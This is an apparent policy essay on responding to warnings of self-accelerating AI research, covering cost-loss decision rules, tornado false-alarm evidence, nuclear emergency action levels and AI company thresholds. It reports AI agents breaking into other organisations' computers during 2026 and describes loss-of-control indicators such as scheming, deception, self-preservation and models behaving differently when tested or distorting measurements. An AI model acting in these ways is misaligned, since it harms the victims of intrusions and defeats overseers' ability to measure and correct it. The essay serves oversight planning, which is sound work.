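A fixed wait before each new model can be used in research restrains the loop more as the loop speeds up, provided that nobody shortens the wait. If a developer finishes a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps each model out of research for about a sixth of that time. If the loop shortens the interval to 42 days, the same wait takes up a third of it. A 90-day wait would prevent a model from helping to build its immediate successor even at the slower pace, although older models and human researchers could continue the work.

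Anthropic had also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors apparently did not see the delay as a disaster, though other news may have moved the price.

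On the same day, OpenAI published an essay in favour of limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* points out that OpenAI's leaders, unlike Amodei, proposed no way to enforce the limits. They may leave some of the enforcement to a joint body. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards organisation by early 2027.

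### What set off the pauses

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed breaches by its own agents. An agent inside someone else's computers is much like an environmental cue, a sign of danger such as water in the street. The breach has a date and sometimes a victim, and nobody can explain it away as the result of good ideas from months earlier, as they could with faster research.

A breach also has an obvious remedy. OpenAI could stop its training, close the gap and start again once it was satisfied with its defences. A faster rise in benchmark scores doesn't show what to fix or when to resume. So breaches may have led to pauses because they were more convincing, or because the company knew what to do about them. Embarrassment may also have played a part, since the victim of the July attack had announced it publicly. Two pauses at one company are too few to tell which of these reasons mattered, and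 the August pause had another cause as well, the forecast that Astra might be dangerous.

Anthropic's training delay that autumn does not fit the pattern. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused it. He announced the delay and the 14-day wait 25 days after METR reported that research at Anthropic had sped up, and 20 days after the company said it had met its own threshold. Measurements may have prompted the wait, which is the only one of these measures aimed directly at self-accelerating AI research. But Amodei had argued for slower development in September, before METR's report and the company's statement, and he attributed the training delay to the need for better security and alignment. Measurement probably made the decision easier without being its only cause.

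Google seems to have received similar signs and carried on. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It may have been more cautious internally than this schedule suggests, because releases don't show how it handled training runs.

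Dramatic events also seem to have moved politicians more than measurements did. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, thinks the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did more than anything else to build support in Congress. This is one observer's impression, but if it is right, officials would find it harder to act early, because research can speed up for months without a dramatic event such as a break-in by an AI agent.

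### Four explanations for limited government action

By December the US government had a voluntary accord and a channel to China but no federal law that slowed AI research. The rule with *p*, *q*, *B* and *C* helps to separate four possible reasons:

- Officials were still seeking confirmation. They had not settled on a value for *p* and thought that they could afford to wait.
- They disbelieved the warning, so *p* was low.
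- They believed it but saw no workable action. Either *B* was low because nothing on offer would help much, or *q* was low because others would not join.
- They thought that slowing down would cost more than the risk justified, so *C* was too high.

Some members of Congress were still gathering information. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and assessments of AI developers, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. More than two dozen House members had joined a new AI caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of incidents and report to Congress. Both efforts resemble the milling that households do after a flood warning, although an audit requirement would also be a protective action.

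Trump's "hoax" remark is the best evidence of disbelief, but he was dismissing the claim that AI would destroy the world. He could reject that claim and still accept that AI research was accelerating. He also objected to the cost of strong regulation, saying it would drive the industry into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A politician who thinks a measure is too expensive may find it easier to tell voters that the threat is invented, so public statements are weak evidence of private belief. The accord and the channel to China suggest that he took some AI risks seriously, though neither required much sacrifice.

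The lack of a workable action best explains the response of the 22 heads of government. They wrote that advanced AI posed serious risks, but few of their countries have a leading developer to regulate. They could ask for an institution but could not make the United States or China join it. The adviser's minister may be in the same position.

Congress has the legal power to regulate the companies but faces a presidential veto. Overriding one takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted to override and the House count stayed at 259, they would still need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that enough members would support rules strong enough to matter. He suggests working around the veto through hearings, popular measures such as whistleblower protection, and budget bills that a president can't easily reject. When Amodei's first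 essay appeared, the House also had only one working week left before its election break, which is enough to explain that delay, whatever members believed about AI.

### The case against slowing down

One serious argument against slowing down is that it would sacrifice too many of AI's benefits. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), which appeared before the summer's incidents, argues that lawmakers who chase their preferred villains overlook enormous possible gains to humanity. It also argues that fewer people will try to advance AI if the government can take over any company whose product is too good. OpenAI also considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, citing medicine, science and cyber defence. For someone with an incurable disease, a year's delay in research could matter more than a risk that may never materialise.

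Competition with China also discourages a pause. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". By his estimate, American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay across the American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a six-month pause would use up at least half. On this view, slowing American development would not improve safety, because an authoritarian government would make the important decisions about AI instead.

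Others distrust whoever would control the speed. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

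The argument about China is strong against a long pause by the United States alone and weaker against a short wait or a deal that both countries can verify. It also depends on American developers being able to keep their lead to themselves. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing American companies' finished models. If so, faster research in California would speed up Chinese AI too, and companies should secure their models before they train stronger ones. The argument from benefits depends on whether a delay would make AI safer. Avoiding a disaster would be worth losing a few months of progress, but if companies used the time badly, people would lose the progress and gain nothing. Le Pogam's point about unaccountable officials applies more to a power to halt research than to a duty to report figures.

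Some critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to permanently ban superintelligent AI, by which they mean systems that match or exceed human abilities or could dominate people.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The four explanations predict different reactions to new evidence and new proposals.

| Explanation | What would move officials | What would count against it |
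|---|---|---|
| Still seeking confirmation | Independent evidence that research is accelerating | They get the evidence they asked for and then ask for more of the same. |
| Disbelief | Very little, except perhaps a shocking event | They privately plan for the threat that they deny in public. |
| No workable action | A drafted bill, or a way to verify what rivals do, with no new evidence about the threat | They turn down a practical, cheap action without proposing another. |
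| Too costly | A cheaper measure, or a verifiable commitment from China | They still refuse when the cost falls sharply. |

METR's assessment of 5 November gave officials the outside confirmation that many of them lacked in September, but Congress's response to it is a poor test of the first explanation. The assessment came two days after the elections, and a Congress with only weeks left was unlikely to pass a major law whatever its members believed. The new Congress's response will be easier to interpret. Members who asked for evidence in 2026 will have METR's assessment, and those who wanted a practical proposal will have Amodei's five elements and Trahan's bill.

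A vote on mandatory reporting would be particularly useful for judging whether members believe the warning, because reporting costs little and does not slow anyone down. Members who think a slowdown is too expensive could still support reporting, while members who disbelieve the warning would have little reason to. But a vote against reporting would not prove disbelief, since some members might fear that stricter rules would follow or object that another committee wrote the bill.

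Public opinion does not seem to be the obstacle to protective action. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows, though respondents don't have to give anything up to say so in a poll.

Records of what officials asked for in private would be better evidence than votes or speeches. Infobae reports in *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (2026) that Altman discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials in July. If the officials asked him for data, they were probably seeking confirmation. If they asked how a slowdown would work or what China would do, the third or fourth explanation would be more likely. Congress could ask both sides for their notes from the meeting.

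## False alarms and triggers agreed in advance

Officials who are still seeking confirmation have to decide how much is enough. In the earlier example, the adviser first put the probability that the warning was true at 10%, and the company's note raised his estimate to 31%. He can't decide whether to act from either figure alone, because the decision also depends on the action's downsides and how much harm it would prevent.

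### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a standard way to combine these. Let *C* be the cost of an action, *L* the loss if the threat is real and nobody acts, and *a* the share of that loss that the action averts. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting costs *C* whatever happens, plus the loss that still gets through, which averages *p*(1 − *a*)*L*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

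$$paL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{aL}$$

This is the earlier rule with the harm prevented, *B*, written as *aL*. In the earlier example, the outside check cost 1 unit and prevented 20 units of harm, so the threshold was 5%. Those figures would fit a loss of 50 units of which the check averts 40%. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give a simpler example in which a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so people should take it whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

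An official who follows this rule will often act on warnings that turn out to be false. Suppose he receives ten warnings, each with a 10% chance of being true. Responding to all ten costs 10 units and prevents 20 units of loss on average, so he comes out ahead even though about nine are false. Anyone who judged him only by his false alarms would wrongly conclude that he was bad at his job.

### When to wait for confirmation

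The 5% threshold compares acting now with never acting, but the adviser can usually wait. Suppose that a check will tell him for certain whether the threat is real, and that by then the action averts only 30% of the loss. If he waits, he pays for the action only when the threat is real, so his average cost is *p*(1 + 35), or 36*p*. Acting now costs 1 + 30*p*. The two are equal at a probability of one in six. Below that it is better to wait, and above it he should act now. More generally, if *b* is the share that a later action averts, waiting is better when

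$$p < \frac{C}{C+(a-b)L}$$

| Probability that the threat is real | Do nothing | Act now | Wait, then act if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| One in six | 8.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 15.0 | 10.0 | 10.8 |

With these numbers, the adviser should have waited for a check at 10% and acted at 31%. Waiting for a check is better than doing nothing in every row, so a check is worth arranging even when the chance is only 5%.

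A more costly action needs stronger evidence. If the action cost 10 units instead of 1, acting now would be better than never acting only if the probability were above 50%, and better than waiting only if it were above 67%. A ministry could therefore send testers to a company on fairly thin evidence and reasonably refuse to order a pause on the same evidence.

Richardson says in *Predictability and economic value* that the cost-loss model has obvious limitations. The version here assumes that the check is free and never wrong, that its result comes before the harm, and that acting later costs the same. It also assumes the official knows how large the loss would be and cares only about average costs. A minister who would accept almost any other loss to avoid a catastrophe should act at a lower probability. One who expects to lose his job over a false alarm will probably wait longer, which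 helps him but not the public.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one detects a real threat 80% of the time and reports a threat 10% of the time when there is none. The average loss from waiting rises to 0.1 + 38.7*p*, and the probability above which acting now is better falls from 17% to about 10%. So the less reliable the check, the less reason there is to wait for it. An adviser who responds to a poor check by asking for another is therefore making a mistake, unless the second is much better or very quick.

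### The price of crying wolf

A false alarm wastes the action people take, and it may also make them less likely to respond next time. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assigns dollar values to the fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. Responding therefore costs $60 and could prevent a $600 loss, so the boy should call the villagers whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely. But villagers who respond to every such call will mostly find no wolf, and in the fable they soon stop coming.

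Roulston and Smith then assume that more people respond when forecasters wait until they are surer. Let *t* be the probability at which forecasters issue a warning. In the simplest case, the share of people who respond equals *t*, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and the precaution costs almost nothing. Warnings then cover a share 1 − *t*² of the expected losses, and the share that people actually avoid is

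$$t(1-t^2)$$

This is largest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%. If everyone always responded, the best threshold would be close to zero. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify a threshold that high.

Raising the threshold for a warning helps much less when forecasters are rarely confident and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith found that it reduced average costs by less than 5% in that case. Takeoff warnings may well fit that description, so the benefit of a higher threshold may be a weak reason for a company to keep quiet until it is fairly sure that its research is accelerating. Roulston and Smith also note that forecasters who give a probability don't have to guess how many false alarms people will tolerate, since each recipient can choose their own threshold.

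### Whether false alarms weaken later responses

Most of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they found 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries, other things being equal. They inferred from this that people in those areas had responded less to warnings, but they did not observe the responses themselves.

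For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month. The odds that a resident had taken some protective action were about 18% lower for every ten percentage points on the county's false alarm ratio. Yet residents had little idea what the ratio was. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Their impression of the frequency also did not predict whether they acted. If false alarms do weaken people's responses, it is apparently not because people keep track of how often they occur.

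*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find that false alarms weakened people's response to tornado warnings. The study used four online surveys, conducted in 2016, of 4,162 people in 12 southeastern US states. The share of warnings that were false alarms averaged about 87% in respondents' counties, but respondents put it at 39%. Neither the actual share nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess them.

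LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect of false alarms in an experiment where students decided each day whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the 354 students were less likely to follow advice to salt when 68% of that advice was a false alarm than when 64% was. But reducing false alarms slightly below the usual level had no significant effect, and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, probably because the advice then missed more freezes. Telling students the probability of a freeze improved both compliance and decisions.

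Lim and colleagues count this experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, but LeClerc and Joslyn said they had found one. The conclusion depends on the comparison, because having more false alarms than usual did harm, but having slightly fewer did not help.

The field studies are harder to reconcile. Trainor and colleagues interviewed hundreds of people, but in only 17 counties, so some other difference between those counties could explain the result. Lim and colleagues covered many more counties, but about 30% of their respondents lived where every recorded warning had been false. Lim and colleagues also asked about a past tornado, which respondents may have remembered poorly, and counted gathering supplies as action. Someone who has learned to gather supplies instead of sheltering would therefore count as fully responsive, despite still being in danger.

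A modest cry-wolf effect seems likely, but none of these studies found anything like the villagers' complete refusal to come. People may also forgive false alarms they consider reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described an event that failed to happen as predicted, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. A company whose takeoff warning turns out wrong could try to show that it had good cause by publishing the scores it relied on and what it has learned since.

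### AI forecasts that came too early, and warnings that came too late

A tornado warning proves true or false within about an hour, but a takeoff warning may remain unresolved for years. Forecasts of this kind go back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. The company released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

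A sceptical minister could cite both as false alarms, but they differ, and the second may not have been a mistake. Good expected the technology to develop faster than it did. OpenAI took a small, reversible precaution, which the cost-loss rule can justify even when the harm never comes. Neither case is much evidence about METR's estimate for Anthropic, which rests on a company's records. The minister has more reason to discount a method that has failed before than to discount everyone who worries about AI.

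Forecasters have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's best score on a set of hard mathematics problems by mid-2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, but the best model scored about 50%. In the Anthropic case, the company told investors in November 2026 that it had already missed a significant acceleration. Failing to warn seems to damage trust, as false alarms do. Lim and colleagues cite work by Ripberger and colleagues, who found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service. A company that withholds a warning to protect its reputation could therefore damage that reputation if the danger turns out to be real.

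*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that signs of danger from AI are unlikely to be clear and will help only if people have prepared a response. Writing in August 2025, they called the response so far "a collective shrug". Their main example of why preparation matters is COVID-19. Many people thought it at least possible that the pandemic had started in a laboratory, yet governments did not ban the riskiest virus research. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same after an AI accident unless officials already know what they want to do.

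OpenAI stopped some training in 2026 after its agents broke into other computers, which counts against the strongest version of this view. But those pauses were short, and each time the company chose the terms after the incident. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI developers to halt now, so they have a reason to doubt that anyone should wait for better evidence. Their point about preparation still holds for officials who plan to wait.

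### Nuclear emergency action levels

A trigger is an observable condition agreed in advance to set off a stated action. It lets people do most of the confirmation before the event, by settling which readings count, how far they can trust the instruments, who decides and what happens next. During the event, they only have to check that the reading is real. The sheriffs near Oroville Dam had no such thresholds and had to work all of this out while the ground was eroding.

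Operators of American nuclear power plants use triggers called emergency action levels. Each is a plant condition that puts an emergency into one of four classes. The table shows example levels for a loss of electricity to a reactor's safety equipment, simplified from a guide by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body.

| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | The plant has had no outside power for 15 minutes. | The operator tells state and local authorities. |
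| Alert | Only one source of power has been left for 15 minutes. | The operator calls in its emergency staff. |
| Site area emergency | There has been no mains or generator power for 15 minutes. | Authorities prepare to protect the public. |
| General emergency | There is no such power, and the operator does not expect to restore it in time to protect the reactor's core. | The operator recommends that people nearby evacuate or stay indoors. |

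The NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, sets the time limits in Appendix E to Part 50 of its regulations. As of 2025, an operator had to be able to assess and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the instruments showing that a level had been exceeded, and to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration. The authorities might therefore hear up to half an hour after the first reading. Operators were not allowed to treat the first 15 minutes as a grace period in which to fix the fault and avoid declaring an emergency.

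In a general emergency, the operator follows a procedure it wrote beforehand to decide what to recommend, and state or local officials decide whether to accept the recommendation. At Three Mile Island, NRC staff instead improvised a recommendation from partly wrong information. Nobody knows how the new system would have performed there, and American operators have apparently never had to declare a general emergency under it.

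The 15-minute limits depend on a century of physics and engineering. An operator knows what happens when a reactor loses cooling and has instruments that can detect the problem. AI companies have no agreed way to measure self-accelerating research, and METR took eleven weeks to estimate Anthropic's pace, with a wide range around the estimate. A ministry could copy the procedure but set longer deadlines. For example, it could require a company to declare within two weeks that an internal estimate had passed a stated figure, and to notify the ministry the next day.

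### Warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for approaching threats. By loss of control, the institute means that an AI system departs from what people have authorised and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results. It proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. There are five warning levels above normal operation:

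| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm |
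| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is large and hard to contain |

These levels could give officials a common vocabulary, but officials could still disagree about which level applies. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. One official could put that at level 1 because it happened in tests, while another could choose level 2 or 3 because the victims were real. It is also unclear from the institute's summary whether a case must meet every condition for level 4 or only one.

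The summary does not attach an action to each level either. It leaves concrete measures to later publications, so the levels rank concern but do not work as triggers. The institute argues that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make this a security priority. That is a good argument for paying attention, but applying the cost-loss rule also requires estimates of what a particular action costs and how much harm it would avert.

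The levels also don't measure the speed of research. The institute mentions recursive self-improvement only as a concern that drift could raise. A company whose well-behaved models tripled the pace of its research could remain at level 0, so an official watching for an intelligence explosion would need a second scale.

### Company thresholds for AI research

The leading developers have thresholds that come closer to serving that purpose. The table lists those in Anthropic's February 2026 policy and the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

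| Company | Threshold | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research makes two years' worth of progress in one year. | Published assessments of the risk and safeguards, without an automatic pause |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024. | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A model is a better research scientist than people are, or OpenAI makes a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
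| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past. | Stronger security and a review of the risk |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. | Still stronger security and a review of the risk |

A company could cross one of these thresholds but not another. If its research became three times as fast, it would pass Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's first one, since an earlier version of that one gave a doubling as an example. It would not reach OpenAI's critical threshold, which requires a fivefold speed-up, unless its models met OpenAI's other test. The baselines also differ, so a minister who hears that a company has "crossed its threshold" has to ask which threshold and what baseline it uses.

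A single cut-off also works badly when the measurement is uncertain. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we loosely treat that interval as a probability range, there was roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. A trigger that required a best estimate of 2 would not have gone off, but one that required a one-in-six chance of exceeding 2 would have. The second kind is better for actions that take little money or effort, because it is based on the downsides of acting and of waiting. However, someone has to state a probability, and people can argue about that too.

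### Triggers that companies revise or game

A company that writes its own trigger can also change it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

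Anthropic had a serious reason for the change, since a pause can do more harm than it prevents if rivals carry on. But the change shows that officials can't rely much on a trigger that the company can rewrite when the promised action starts to look too burdensome. By the time Anthropic said in November that it had met its research threshold, it had already dropped the old pledge, so the 14-day wait that followed was voluntary.

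Nuclear operators have less freedom, because they must agree their first set of emergency action levels with state and local governments and get the NRC's approval. They need its approval again to replace the whole scheme. An AI company could adopt a weaker version without a new law. It could promise that no change to its triggers would take effect for 90 days, and publish what the old trigger would have required during that time. The company could still break the promise, but outsiders would be able to tell.

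Companies can also game a trigger without rewriting it. If the threshold depends on the share of research that AI leads, managers can have a person sign off on more of the work. If it depends on a benchmark, they can leave their best model out of the test, or they could stop measuring altogether. The AI systems might distort the results too, since the Institute for Security and Technology lists evidence that models behave differently when they detect a test.

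Using several measures makes gaming harder, especially if an embedded evaluator collects some of them. Chan and colleagues proposed measures of research automation that could be used. The company and the ministry could also agree to treat a missing measurement as a crossed threshold. A company that failed to produce its quarterly estimate would then have to take the first protective action, so it would gain nothing by skipping the measurement.

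### Small first steps and named confirmers

The choice between acting and waiting is easier if a small step can keep the main action available. Suppose that holding a training run for a few days costs 0.2 units and preserves the full 40% reduction in harm while someone checks. If the check is perfect, the average cost is 0.2 + 31*p*. Holding the run is then better than simply waiting at any probability above 4%, and better than taking the full action at once at any probability below 80%. The adviser would therefore choose to hold the run both before the note, when the probability is 10%, and after it, when the probability is 31%.

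But the step has to preserve the option. Asking for more data while the run goes ahead takes little effort but doesn't do that. The step also has to be easy to undo. A ministry that announced a temporary restriction on AI research might find it politically harder to end than to start.

The company and the ministry could turn this into a short written agreement. The example below is invented, and nobody has tested anything like it.

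| Trigger | Who confirms it | First step | When the step ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's estimate gives at least a one-in-six chance that the pace has doubled. | The embedded evaluator, within three days | The company holds its next training run. | After 14 days, unless the evaluator asks for one extension |
| The evaluator thinks a doubling more likely than not. | A second evaluator, within two weeks | The company stops using its newest model in research, except for safety work. | When both evaluators agree that safety tests have caught up |
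| Two successive models confirm the doubling. | Both evaluators and the government's testing institute, within a month | The minister asks the other developers for the same figures and calls them to a meeting. | When the minister publishes a decision |

Naming the confirmers in advance saves the time that the adviser spent looking for a scientist who could talk to him. The evaluators can sign their confidentiality agreements and learn the company's systems before anyone needs them. A deadline is equally important, because the calculations assume that the result arrives while the action can still help. If the evaluator misses the deadline, the step should go ahead, because otherwise the company could delay it by handing over data slowly.

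A written agreement can still fail if people have forgotten it or a phone number is wrong. American nuclear operators have to hold an emergency exercise every two years and practise regularly with state and local authorities. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through an imagined loss of control over AI, and reports that the exercises revealed a gap in how people understood the consequences. Its summary does not say who took part or how the institute measured the gap, and the finding does not show that practice would close it.

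A drill probably tests the arrangements better than it tests the people. It can reveal that the deputy has left the ministry or that nobody is authorised to hold the run at a weekend. But people don't always respond to an imagined hurricane as they do to a real one, so a drill can't show whether a minister would accept a real delay that cost a company millions. The safety lead could start by sending the ministry a practice note late on a Friday and timing how long a named official takes to acknowledge it. She should put "exercise" in the first line, because the false missile alert in Hawaii went out during a drill.
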